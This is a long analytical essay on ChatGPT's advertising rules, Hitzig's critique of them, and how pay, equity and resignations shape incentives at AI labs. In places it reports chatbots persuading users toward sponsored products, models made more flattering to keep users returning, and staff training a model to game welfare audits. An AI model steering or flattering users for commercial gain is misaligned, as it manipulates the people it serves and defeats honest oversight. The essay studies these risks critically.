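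OpenAI can also offer persuasive ads without changing ChatGPT's own answers. In September it began testing "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). OpenAI had said in January that users might soon be able to question an ad, so the test didn't reverse its earlier position. But these agents most closely resemble the book experiment's labelled, persuading chatbot, which got 55.5% of people to choose a sponsored book.

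### How much the money matters

Hitzig's fourth step looks weak on current figures, because ads bring in no more than about 6% of OpenAI's revenue. If a looser rule drove away customers worth 6% of revenue, OpenAI would lose as much as it earns from all its ads.

But most of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses, which don't see ads, so it can loosen the rules for free users without affecting the customers who pay it most. In the spring it told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The 2030 figure is twice OpenAI's current total revenue.

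The forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users in 2030, or about $36 of advertising income per user per year. At the current run rate, OpenAI earns about $2 per user. To meet the forecast, it would need slightly more than twice as many users and roughly fifteen to twenty times as much income from each. Expanding to new countries and attracting more advertisers can provide some of that growth. The rest would have to come from showing more ads, targeting them better or making them more persuasive, and OpenAI's rules limit all three.

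OpenAI is also behind schedule. Even if ads earned money at an annual rate of $1 billion from launch, $2 billion from September and $3 billion from Cyber Monday to the end of December, they would bring in only about $1.3 billion in 2026, roughly half the forecast. A company that has promised investors this growth can come under pressure long before it depends on the income.

OpenAI has already changed its attitude to ads once. Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Sam Altman called them a "last resort" two years before OpenAI launched them. This was an opinion rather than a promise, but the company abandoned it when it wanted the money.

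### What changed between February and December

OpenAI expanded the programme quickly. Ads reached 31 European countries on 24 August, according to B.T.'s *OpenAI med ændringer* (2026). By October they ran in 83 countries, or 89 by EconoTimes' count. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Some of the rules also changed.

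| Subject | January and February 2026 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on answers | None | None, according to OpenAI |
| Advertisers' access to chats | None | None, according to OpenAI |
| Information used to choose ads | Current chat; from February also past chats and reactions to ads | Depends on country and settings |
| Targeting | Promise of "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" | Custom audiences and tracking of purchases |
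| Sensitive topics | No ads near health, mental health or politics | Some health and finance ads allowed |
| Format | Labelled ads below answers | Also visual ads during image generation; sponsored agents in tests |

OpenAI's two central promises remain in place, but most of the limits around them have loosened. Custom audiences normally let an advertiser target a group it has chosen, such as its past customers. This seems to conflict with the promise about narrow targeting, unless OpenAI requires the groups to be large. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) counts four rule changes between March and August. Allowing health ads doesn't necessarily break the January rule, which covered the conversations that ads could appear beside, because a vitamin company could advertise below a recipe.

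OpenAI has been stricter in some places. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the ads that arrived in late August drew only on the current conversation, not on past chats or memories. OpenAI introduced the visual ads in October with *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

OpenAI can fairly say it never promised to keep these details fixed. In January it wrote that it would "refine how ads show up over time", and in February that it would expand as its safeguards matured. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But those measures may not detect the problem Hitzig fears. In the book experiment, people were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page, even when the chatbots were steering them.

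OpenAI has been less consistent this year about the principle that trust comes before revenue. On 31 August, it wrote that protecting users' trust "remains our North Star". In a December memo, Brockman called revenue the North Star instead. The memo didn't repeal the advertising principles, but an employee who has to choose between trust and revenue now has a more recent instruction that favours revenue.

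After ten months, Hitzig's conclusion is therefore partly right. OpenAI's conduct has so far matched its clearest promises, but the rules it kept vague were a poor guide to what it did later. Breaking the clear promises would also carry a legal risk, because US law forbids deceptive advertising and OpenAI repeatedly says in public that ads don't influence answers. The law would offer less protection if OpenAI openly announced a new rule.

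### The Facebook comparison

Hitzig's main evidence about the long run is Facebook's history. In its early years, she writes, the company promised that users would control their data and vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found that Facebook had made private information public through privacy changes it marketed as giving users more control. Facebook settled the case in 2011 without admitting the charges.

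OpenAI could withdraw its promises, as Facebook could, but the two businesses are less alike. Almost all of Facebook's revenue has come from advertising, while OpenAI gets most of its money from businesses and also sells subscriptions without ads. People who left Facebook lost touch with friends who stayed, whereas a ChatGPT user who switches to Claude or Gemini loses only a chat history. The comparison would be stronger if the 2030 forecast came true, because ads would then be a major source of OpenAI's income.

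One company's failure also can't show how often promises like these fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* adds the example of Google, whose search ads have become more intrusive over the years. Both companies depend on advertising, and their examples make it plausible, but not certain, that OpenAI will gradually loosen its rules.

### What Anthropic's promise costs

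Anthropic said in a Super Bowl commercial that Claude would remain free of ads, Axios reports. The promise gives users an alternative as ads spread. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google shows ads around the AI summaries on its search page, and in some markets within them, and that Microsoft shows ads in Copilot.

Anthropic's promise not to run ads costs it little at present. As Hitzig points out, Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy. If Claude had 100 million weekly users (an invented figure) and earned $2 a year from each through ads, that would bring in $200 million, or 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Even OpenAI's advertising business, at its Cyber Monday peak, would add only about 4% to Anthropic's revenue.

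Anthropic may well gain more than that from business customers who like the promise. It would face a real test if Claude had a huge free audience and each user were worth $36 a year. The promise makes a reversal more embarrassing, though, because so many people saw it.

Products built on Claude could also steer users for commercial reasons, even if Claude itself has no ads. Anthropic sells its models to other companies, and a travel site could instruct one to favour certain airlines, as Wu and colleagues did. They argue that both developers and the websites that deploy chatbots should be responsible for them.

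### Hitzig's remedies

Hitzig's first proposal is a surcharge on businesses that use AI for work people used to do, which would fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telecom carriers already pay into a similar fund that keeps phone and broadband affordable in rural areas and for low-income households. The surcharge looks manageable today. Business customers bring in more than half of OpenAI's roughly $50 billion a year, so a surcharge of at most 12% would replace even $3 billion of advertising. It could not replace $100 billion, but it would only need to cover the cost of free users, not the profits OpenAI hopes to make from them.

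If only one lab added 12% to its prices, it would lose customers to its competitors. The telecom fund works because the law makes every carrier contribute, and an AI surcharge would probably need a law too.

She also suggests accepting ads but giving a board of independent experts and user representatives binding authority over the data. The board would decide which conversations OpenAI could use for targeting, what counted as a material change of policy, and what users were told. For example, such a board might have had to approve custom audiences before advertisers could use them.

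The precedents are less encouraging. German law gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, but workers, unlike users, have an interest in the company's revenue. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content, but Hitzig concedes that critics doubt its effectiveness. A board that controlled only data would also fail to detect a model that argues for sponsors, which was the greater danger in the experiments. To check for that, the board would need both access to OpenAI's training and staff to examine it.

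Hitzig's last proposal is to put users' data in a trust or cooperative that has a legal duty to them. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, store their health data there and decide case by case whether researchers may use it. A trust could hold years of old chats in the same way and refuse to let advertisers profit from them. It would have less control over ads matched to the current conversation, because ChatGPT has to read that conversation to answer. Few people would also want to give consent before every ad.

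## Pay, equity and performance targets

Hitzig's remedies would change who pays for free access and who controls users' data, but not how the people who decide what a chatbot does are paid. If a product manager earns more when subscriptions rise, she has a reason to work on subscriptions, which leaves her less time for other work.

### Paying for what a company can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores puts more effort into teaching basic skills, but she may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and essay writing, which the tests don't cover.

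A small version of their model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a product manager at an AI lab divides her effort between raising revenue (e1), which her employer can measure, and serving users' welfare (e2), which it can't. Her effort costs her (e1² + e2²)/2 + k·e1·e2, where k is the extent to which work on one task makes the other more tiring. She earns a bonus of b for each unit of e1. She also cares about users, so each unit of e2 gives her satisfaction worth m. She raises each kind of effort until another unit would cost her as much as it brings:

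- b = e1 + k·e2
- m = e2 + k·e1

Solving the two equations gives e1 = (b − km)/(1 − k²) and e2 = (m − kb)/(1 − k²). With k = 0.5 and m = 1, her choices are:

| Bonus rate b | Effort on revenue | Effort on welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.8 | 1.73 | 0.13 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 |

She cares about users just as much in the last row as in the first. If her concern were slightly weaker, at 0.9, a bonus of 1.8 would be enough to make her stop working on welfare.

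An employer who values both tasks should therefore offer a smaller bonus. Leaving aside the cost of making the employee's income uncertain, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the best bonus at B1 − k·B2, where B1 and B2 are what a unit of revenue effort and a unit of welfare effort are worth to the employer. If k is 0.5 and revenue effort is worth 1.8, the best bonus is 1.8 when welfare effort is worth nothing and 1.0 when it is worth 1.6. The formula includes only the employer's gains and losses. When a chatbot leaves users lonelier, the users bear most of the loss, so a lab that sets bonuses to suit itself will set them too high for its users.

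Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove the stronger result that a fixed wage is the best contract when the unmeasured task is essential and time spent on one task is taken from the other. They assume that people like some work for its own sake and will follow directions about how to divide it between the tasks. Any bonus for the measured task would shift all of that work to it.

These results depend on k. If k is zero, the two tasks don't compete, and the manager's effort on welfare stays at 1 whatever the bonus. If k is negative, each task makes the other easier, and a revenue bonus helps users. k may be negative for coding tools, where a fix that makes the program work also keeps the customer. That is less likely for a companion chatbot that could earn more by flattering people.

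### How the labs pay their staff

Lab staff receive a salary and equity, which is ownership in the company given as pay. Equity usually comes as options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) or restricted stock units (RSUs, promises of shares once certain conditions are met). Employees earn both in stages by staying at the company, a process called vesting.

At Anthropic's listing price of $83, the shares behind employees' options and RSUs were worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Staff would have to pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, which lowers the value per employee only to about $42.9 million. This average doesn't show what a typical employee has, because early staff hold far more than recent hires. At least 400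 early hires have $100 million or more, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026). About $85 billion of the total was in RSUs that employees had not yet worked long enough to earn.

OpenAI's stock-based pay was $4.4 billion in 2024, more than five times the year before, Muppidi and Mascarenhas report in *AI Investors’ Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire*. That is one year's cost, whereas Anthropic's $232.5 billion is the value of several years of grants at the 2026 listing price.

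Meta bid up researchers' pay in 2025. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and the New York Times reported a package of about $250 million over four years for one 24-year-old researcher. Such offers were rare, and Meta's median employee received about $417,000 in 2024.

OpenAI responded in August 2025 by promising about 1,000 researchers and engineers retention bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to be paid quarterly over two years. That December it dropped a rule that made new staff wait six months for their first shares to vest, so a new hire who soon regretted joining had less to lose by leaving.

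Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the labs arrange occasional sales. OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion. By June 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). That August, OpenAI bought back $7 billion of shares from employees at a valuation of $852 billion (Rahmoune, 2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*). Employees who have sold enough to live on can afford to object or resign, while those still waiting for the next sale depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI once used that dependence to keep former staff quiet.

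Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how it decides bonuses and promotions for product staff. OpenAI set a goal of 5% more daily users in late 2025, for example, but outsiders don't know whether anyone's pay depended on it. The table above therefore describes a risk at these companies rather than a known bonus scheme.

### What a higher valuation is worth to an engineer

An Anthropic engineer with 100,000 RSUs would have held $8.3 million in stock at the listing price. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which would have raised the value of her holding by about $1.4 million.

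Her own work has much less effect on her wealth. If she built a feature that added $1 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company, her stake would grow by 0.07%, or about $5,500. She would be unlikely to make the company's chatbot more flattering for that amount. A bonus tied to how often users return to one product could easily pay her more.

The pressure is much stronger when a decision affects the whole company. If delaying a model for safety lowered the share price by 5%, she would lose $415,000 and an employee with the average holding would lose $2.2 million. Anyone who argued for the delay would be asking all their colleagues to accept large losses. OpenAI's staff shared a financial interest of this kind during their revolt in November 2023, when a large share sale was pending.

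New stock options reward risk more than shares do. A new option to buy at $83 earns $14 if the share price rises to $97, and if the price falls to $69, its holder doesn't use it. An old option to buy at $2.91, by contrast, gains and loses value almost exactly as a share does.

There is also a good case for equity. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food restaurants run by franchisees, who keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, with identical ones run by employed managers, who typically get no bonus on sales or profit. They argue that the pay differs because the franchisee owns the restaurant's future value and so has a reason to protect it while pursuing sales today. A lab employee with shares likewise loses money if the company ruins its reputation. But her shares lose no value when harm to users never becomes public, or when investors don't expect it to cost the company anything.

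Large rewards can also change who applies. Fore writes that Anthropic tries to hire people who care more about the work than the money. But some candidates have spent more than $4,000 on coaching for its interviews, according to Fortune (2026), and the founder of one coaching company justified the cost by pointing to the rise in salary. In the model, each applicant who comes for the money lowers the average m.

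### What the leaders stand to gain

Sam Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, and his salary was $76,001 in 2023. He described his indirect interest, through an old investment in the start-up investor Y Combinator, as a "tiny, tiny sliver" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He now regrets turning down shares, because people distrusted a motive they couldn't see. When asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true" and mentioned wanting to have an impact and leave a mark.

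Altman therefore has little direct financial reason to chase a high share price, which may be why he calmly said that the stock might fall "a lot" after a listing. In the same interview, he said that OpenAI was ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could. Less than three months later, Brockman, who does own shares, made revenue the company's north star. Altman still needs the support of investors and staff who own shares, and he has invested in other companies that do business with OpenAI. Reddit, for example, licensed data to OpenAI in 2024, when Altman was one of its largest shareholders.

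Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $18 million in 2025 and his sister Daniela, the president, received $16.4 million, mostly in equity, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*. Their salaries doubled to $1.4 million each in July 2026. Anthropic also gave each of them options this year and about 2.9 million restricted stock units (RSUs), worth roughly $244 million at the listing price. Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that the RSUs vest quarterly over several years if the Amodeis stay.

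Elon Musk's awards at SpaceX, which owns xAI, depend much more on results. He gets up to 1.3 billion restricted shares if the company reaches certain market values and, depending on the award, establishes a human colony on Mars or data centres in space. The Amodeis don't have to reach a target, but this matters less than it seems because each already owns about 240 million shares. A 1% rise in Anthropic's share price makes Dario Amodei about $200 million richer, which is more than 140 times his annual salary. Changing next year's pay package would barely affect the incentive to raise the share price.

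### Giving the shares away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy. Together, the pledged shares would be worth about $111 billion at the listing price. According to Sataua's *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026), the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the founders can keep their votes after giving away most of their shares. By the end of September, Dario Amodei had placed 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, 2026). That is about 2% of the shares listed under his name.

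A donor may still want a high share price. If Amodei keeps his pledge, $40 million of the $200 million from a 1% rise would go to him and $160 million to charity. He would keep about $4 billion in total, so the extra $40 million would hardly change his life. But $160 million could pay for many malaria nets, and the thousandth net protects a child about as well as the first. A generous founder could therefore care more about the share price than a selfish one who already has all he wants.

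The reply is that someone who gives money away to do good should also count the harm done in earning it. If a product decision raises the share price but hurts millions of users, a careful donor would reject it unless the gifts did more good than the decision did harm. But he can calculate the value of his gifts from the share price, while he would have to guess the harm. A donor can therefore, with a clear conscience, favour the measurable result for the same reason as the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example.

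The pledge removes one suspicion, that the founders want the money mainly for themselves, but only to the extent that people trust them to follow through.

Employees can give shares too, and Anthropic matches their gifts. In early job advertisements, it offered to add three shares for each one donated, on up to half of a grant. In later ones, it offered one for one, on up to a quarter. Suppose the engineer with 100,000 shares gives 25,000 and Anthropic adds 25,000. A one-dollar rise in the share price is then worth $75,000 to her and $50,000 to her charities. The total is $125,000, compared with $100,000 if she gave nothing, and it could reach $250,000 under the early terms. Matching therefore increases the amount of good that depends on the share price. Other shareholders bear the cost, which is the subject of Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

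Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund was worth about $70 billion at the listing price and could support nonprofits or make direct payments to people whose work AI affects. Those recipients would also benefit from a rising share price. If they included organisations that monitor AI companies, some of Anthropic's critics would have a financial interest in its success.

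### Sales targets and social goals at other companies

Sales targets can lead staff to act against customers' interests. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, managers set branch staff quotas for selling accounts and cards, with a goal of eight products per household, and staff met them partly by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other authorities fined the bank $185 million in 2016. By then, the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years, and its consultants had found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that might be unauthorised. The bank later raised its estimate to as many as 3.5 million accounts, and in 2020 it paid a further $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

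The suspect accounts identified in 2016 had brought in only about $2.4 million in fees, so the quotas had failed even as a measure of revenue. Staff found it easier to create accounts than to sell useful ones. An AI lab would find the equivalent behaviour harder to detect. A bank can ask a customer whether she opened an account, but a user who returns daily to a flattering chatbot may sincerely say it helps her even if it doesn't.

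Facebook had based staff bonuses on company goals such as user growth, sharing and product quality. In February 2019 Mark Zuckerberg told staff that bonuses would also reflect progress on social issues, such as harmful content. But the company gave its priorities no fixed weights and left its directors to judge the results, so outsiders could not calculate how much of a bonus an executive would lose if harmful content increased. The company, now called Meta, raised its top executives' target bonus from 75% of salary to 200% in 2025.

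In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found the same vagueness in chief executives' pay at the largest American companies. Just over half of these companies tied pay to environmental, social or governance (ESG) goals. Most of the goals covered a small part of what matters to workers, customers or communities, and most companies disclosed too little for outsiders to check them. They argue that narrow goals can draw attention away from everything else that affects these groups, which is the multitask problem again, and that vague goals let executives raise their own pay.

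Shira Cohen and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (2023). They studied more than 4,000 companies in 21 countries, where the share tying executive pay to ESG goals rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Companies that adopted these goals later improved on measures such as carbon emissions. But the goals may not have caused the improvement, because a company that already plans to cut emissions may add the goal to its pay scheme at the same time. Emissions are also much easier to measure than a user's wellbeing.

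In *ESG Overperformance?* (2024), Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett found that only 2% of 247 large American companies reported that their executives missed all of their ESG targets, while 22% reported that they missed all of their financial targets. Executives may have tried harder to meet the ESG targets, but more likely boards made those targets easier.

### Pay designs and how people could game them

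A lab could pay the people who test its models a fixed salary, with no bonus for launches. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and other tasks in a separate job. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, adds that the case for narrow jobs is weaker when workers have moral motives, since they are less inclined to neglect poorly rewarded tasks. Separating the jobs also helps only if testers can stop a launch. When OpenAI's Model Behavior team warned about HH, managers relied on the metrics and launched it anyway. Managers could also undermine fixed pay by promoting testers who approve launches. Testers who own shares in the lab would still lose money from a delay. The lab could instead pay them in cash or in shares of other companies, but few would accept that after seeing what their colleagues' equity became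 worth.

Deferral gives slow harm time to appear before staff collect their reward. Anthropic considered unusually long restrictions on selling after its listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. In the end, staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, which gives them a particular interest in how those results look. Executives can get around a longer wait by borrowing against their shares or making trades that pay out if the price falls. If unvested shares lapse on departure, deferral also has the drawback that staff lose more money by resigning in protest.

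A clawback lets a company take back pay after it discovers wrongdoing. Wells Fargo recovered or cancelled well over $100 million from two senior executives, but only after a public scandal. American stock exchanges now require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on misstated financial results. The rule doesn't cover harm to users, or shares that vest simply because an executive stayed, which is how the Amodeis' RSUs vest according to Gerut. A lab could write a broader clause, but its directors would have to accuse colleagues to enforce it, and executives would have a reason to avoid commissioning any study that might find harm.

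Capped returns limit how much anyone can earn from success. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and it removed the caps when it restructured in 2025. A cap near the current price would have a stronger effect than one that high, which makes no difference for years. If the engineer could never receive more than $83 a share, she would gain nothing from growth but would still lose from a disaster, so she would have good reason to be careful. The company could undo the cap's effect by giving her new shares every year or by raising the limit when it began to matter. Rivals without a cap would also try to hire her.

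The most direct approach is to reward user welfare itself. Outside auditors could give a new version of a chatbot to some randomly chosen users, leave others on the old one, and compare the two groups' friendships, sleep and mental health six months later. In the model, a bonus of 0.4 for each unit of welfare effort would bring that effort back up from 0.13 to 0.67, even with the revenue bonus at 1.8.

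Staff who knew the audit questions in advance might train the model to encourage users to say they feel well, or steer fragile people away from the product before the audit. Auditors could make this harder by choosing the users themselves, checking records as well as answers, and picking the measures at random after the performance period ends. They would also need to be independent of the executives whose bonuses they decide.

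A lab could get the same effort on welfare without an auditor by cutting the revenue bonus from 1.8 to 1.0. But effort on revenue would then fall from 1.73 to 0.67, compared with 1.47 under the audited bonus. Cutting the revenue bonus is cheaper and more reliable, but OpenAI would find it very hard to accept because it is already short of its revenue forecast.

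## What a resignation can show about a company

Outsiders can't see how OpenAI or Anthropic sets a product manager's bonus, but they can see people resign, and some of those people publicly explain why. A resignation alone doesn't show that a company is badly run, because people leave well-run companies too. The public explanations can seem persuasive because the people giving them knew the company from the inside and often gave up money to leave.

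### How far a protest should change an outsider's mind

A departure is evidence of bad incentives only as far as it is likelier when incentives are bad than when they are good. If a researcher would have quit either way, her resignation shows nothing about the company's incentives, however angry her letter. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the event if incentives are bad ÷ probability if they are good)

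Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has 200 safety staff and an outsider initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its incentives are bad. If the lab is healthy, 30 of the 200 leave each year and 5% of those who leave protest publicly. If it is unhealthy, 50 leave and 10% of them protest. If each person who leaves decides independently whether to protest, the chance of at least one protest in a year is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79 in the healthy lab and 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.99 in the unhealthy one.

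| Public protests in a year | Chance in a healthy lab | Chance in an unhealthy lab | Belief that incentives are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 35% |
| At least 3 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 67% |
| At least 5 | 0.016 | 0.57 | 94% |

Learning that somebody protested barely changes the outsider's belief, because a healthy lab of this size would also have a protest in most years. Five protests are about 36 times as likely in the unhealthy lab as in the healthy one, so learning of five would change that belief a great deal.

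The outsider's belief is only 35%, even though each leaver is twice as likely to protest in the unhealthy lab, because newspapers report the one who protests and ignore the 29 who don't. The outsider therefore has to consider how likely it was that at least one of the 30 would protest. If the outsider had instead picked one leaver at random and found that she had protested, the belief would rise to 46%.

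The 94% is too high if resignations prompt one another. The calculation treats five protests as five separate judgements, but a researcher may speak out because her friend just did, or a whole team may leave after one argument with a manager. Suppose leavers at both labs decide in groups of five, and each group either protests together or stays silent. The healthy lab has six groups and a 26% chance of five or more protests, while the unhealthy lab has ten groups and a 65% chance. Five protests now raise the probability that a lab is unhealthy from 30% to only 51%.

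Some people leave in groups. Tom Hurd, founder of the data company Zeki, said researchers who leave Google DeepMind to start companies have been "bringing some of their friends with them" (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Many accountants who quit their firms had discussed leaving for months with coworkers, mentors or supervisors, according to a survey covered in The Trusted Professional.

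With the original numbers, a year with no protest would lower the belief from 30% to 1%. This holds only if people who leave feel free to speak, and some labs have used contracts to stop them from speaking.

### How many people leave each lab

To judge a run of resignations, an outsider needs to know how often people leave anyway. SignalFire (2025), an investment firm's report on tech hiring, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many new employees were still at each lab two years later. Those employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki's newer figures, which Nolan reported in August 2026, cover only researchers and advanced engineers and compare how many join with how many leave.

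| | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly loss | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new, and its Meta figure covers the whole company. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) put yearly attrition at twelve large technology companies at about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design staff. OpenAI's 18% is slightly lower than Meta's figure and higher than those rates, but it covers people in their first two years, who may be more likely to leave than established staff. A steady flow of people out of OpenAI is therefore roughly what an outsider should expect, even if nothing is wrong.

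Hires per departure can mislead because a fast-growing company hires many people even if it also loses many. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by an average of 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. If both grew at those rates in 2025, departures that year equalled about 7% of Anthropic's staff at the start of the year and 21% of OpenAI's. Growth therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the two labs. But Anthropic's staff may have stayed because they liked how it was run or because their shares were rising quickly. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also cautions that retention is hard to judge at companies as young as OpenAI and Anthropic.

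Changes within one lab are easier to interpret than differences between labs. DeepMind made about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023 and about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. Over that period, Google organised the lab more tightly around its Gemini models, and DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some research papers. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google. His account is evidence that commercial pressure increased, but he described a loss of research freedom, which can happen without harming users.

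### Other reasons people leave

Money is the most obvious alternative explanation. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues had left for cash-heavy offers and for shares in labs that had not yet gone public, but they also mentioned low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If concern about safety had been the main motive, Meta would probably not have attracted almost as many as Anthropic.

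Others leave to found a company. One former DeepMind researcher raised $1.1 billion in his start-up's first funding round, so a scientist with a good idea may resign without having a grievance.

Exhaustion is also a common reason to resign, and it can be hard to separate from other motives. In the summer of 2026, a co-founder of the AI start-up Thinking Machines announced that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Days later, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. She may have been both tired and attracted by the new job.

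Some people who appear to resign were dismissed or were about to be. A dismissed employee has a reason to describe the company unfavourably, and the company has a reason to do the same to her if she criticised it. Outsiders often can't tell whose account is right.

People also differ in what they believe about AI. Imagine two researchers who agree on every fact about their lab's safety testing. One expects dangerous systems in twenty years and thinks the testing is adequate for now. The other expects them in two years and resigns. Outsiders learn about her forecast from her resignation, and they should give that forecast as much weight as one from a similar expert who had never worked there. Safety teams attract people with strong views about AI risk, so even a careful lab may see resignations like hers.

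Journalists sometimes group together departures that had different causes. In February 2026 at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, and Tech Brew's *One exit after another* treated this as a sign of a wider ethical problem. Hitzig had objected to OpenAI's ads, and a safety researcher at Anthropic wrote of pressure to set aside what mattered most. But the other two, both co-founders of xAI, posted friendly farewells, and Elon Musk suggested he had pushed them out. That leaves one protest each at OpenAI and Anthropic, and in the example, one protest at a lab raised the belief from 30% to 35%.

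### What makes a departure informative

Resigning is a costly signal if it means giving up more money than someone insincere would. At Anthropic's listing price, unvested stock came to about $16 million per employee. Someone who gives that up to work for a charity probably has a serious reason. But the signal depends on the net loss, and a rival lab may offer new shares to replace the old ones. For the same reason, many resignations just after a date when staff can sell shares would be weaker evidence than the same number just before it.

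A large sacrifice shows that the person is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Specific claims help more because outsiders can check them. "The company has lost its way" is almost impossible to check, while "managers launched this version after the tone team objected" describes an event that other employees, documents or a court could confirm. Once somebody has confirmed it, the resignation hardly matters. People can also now compare Hitzig's forecast that OpenAI would loosen its advertising rules with what the company did, without judging her motives.

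It also matters whether the person who resigned could see the facts. A product manager who attended the launch meeting is a better witness to it than a famous scientist who wasn't there. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Yuqing Zhou and Christos Makridis, describes how access to information affected employees' ratings of their companies on the review site Glassdoor between 2008 and 2016. While financial misconduct was still secret, average ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations, mostly among older staff, people in the headquarters state and people likely to be managers. After the misconduct became public, ratings were down by 0.32 standard deviations, and the effect was stronger among newer and less educated staff, who had probably learned of it from the news.

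Agreement between people who didn't confer is much stronger evidence than a joint letter. If a researcher in London and a salesperson in San Francisco who have never met describe the same meeting in the same way, they are unlikely to be repeating a rumour. Ten people who sign one letter may each have reached their own judgement, or nine of them may have trusted the person who wrote it.

An employee's next job can also reveal why they left. The Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* describes a study in which Mark DesJardine and Forrest Briscoe tracked job moves at 735 large American companies from 2013 to 2020. After a company incurred penalties equal to 5% of its annual revenue, turnover rose by 3.93%, which would mean only about one extra departure a year in the example lab. The destinations were more revealing, because leavers tended to join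 companies with cleaner records, often in the same industry. The rise in turnover exceeded 10% when the company committed a new kind of violation, according to *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026).

A departing employee's destination is harder to interpret when it is another AI lab. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety seriously, but its shares were also rising quickly in value, so concern about safety, money or both could explain a move there. A move to a university or a nonprofit at a fraction of the pay would be harder to explain as a financial decision.

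### Whether turnover and employee reviews predict misconduct

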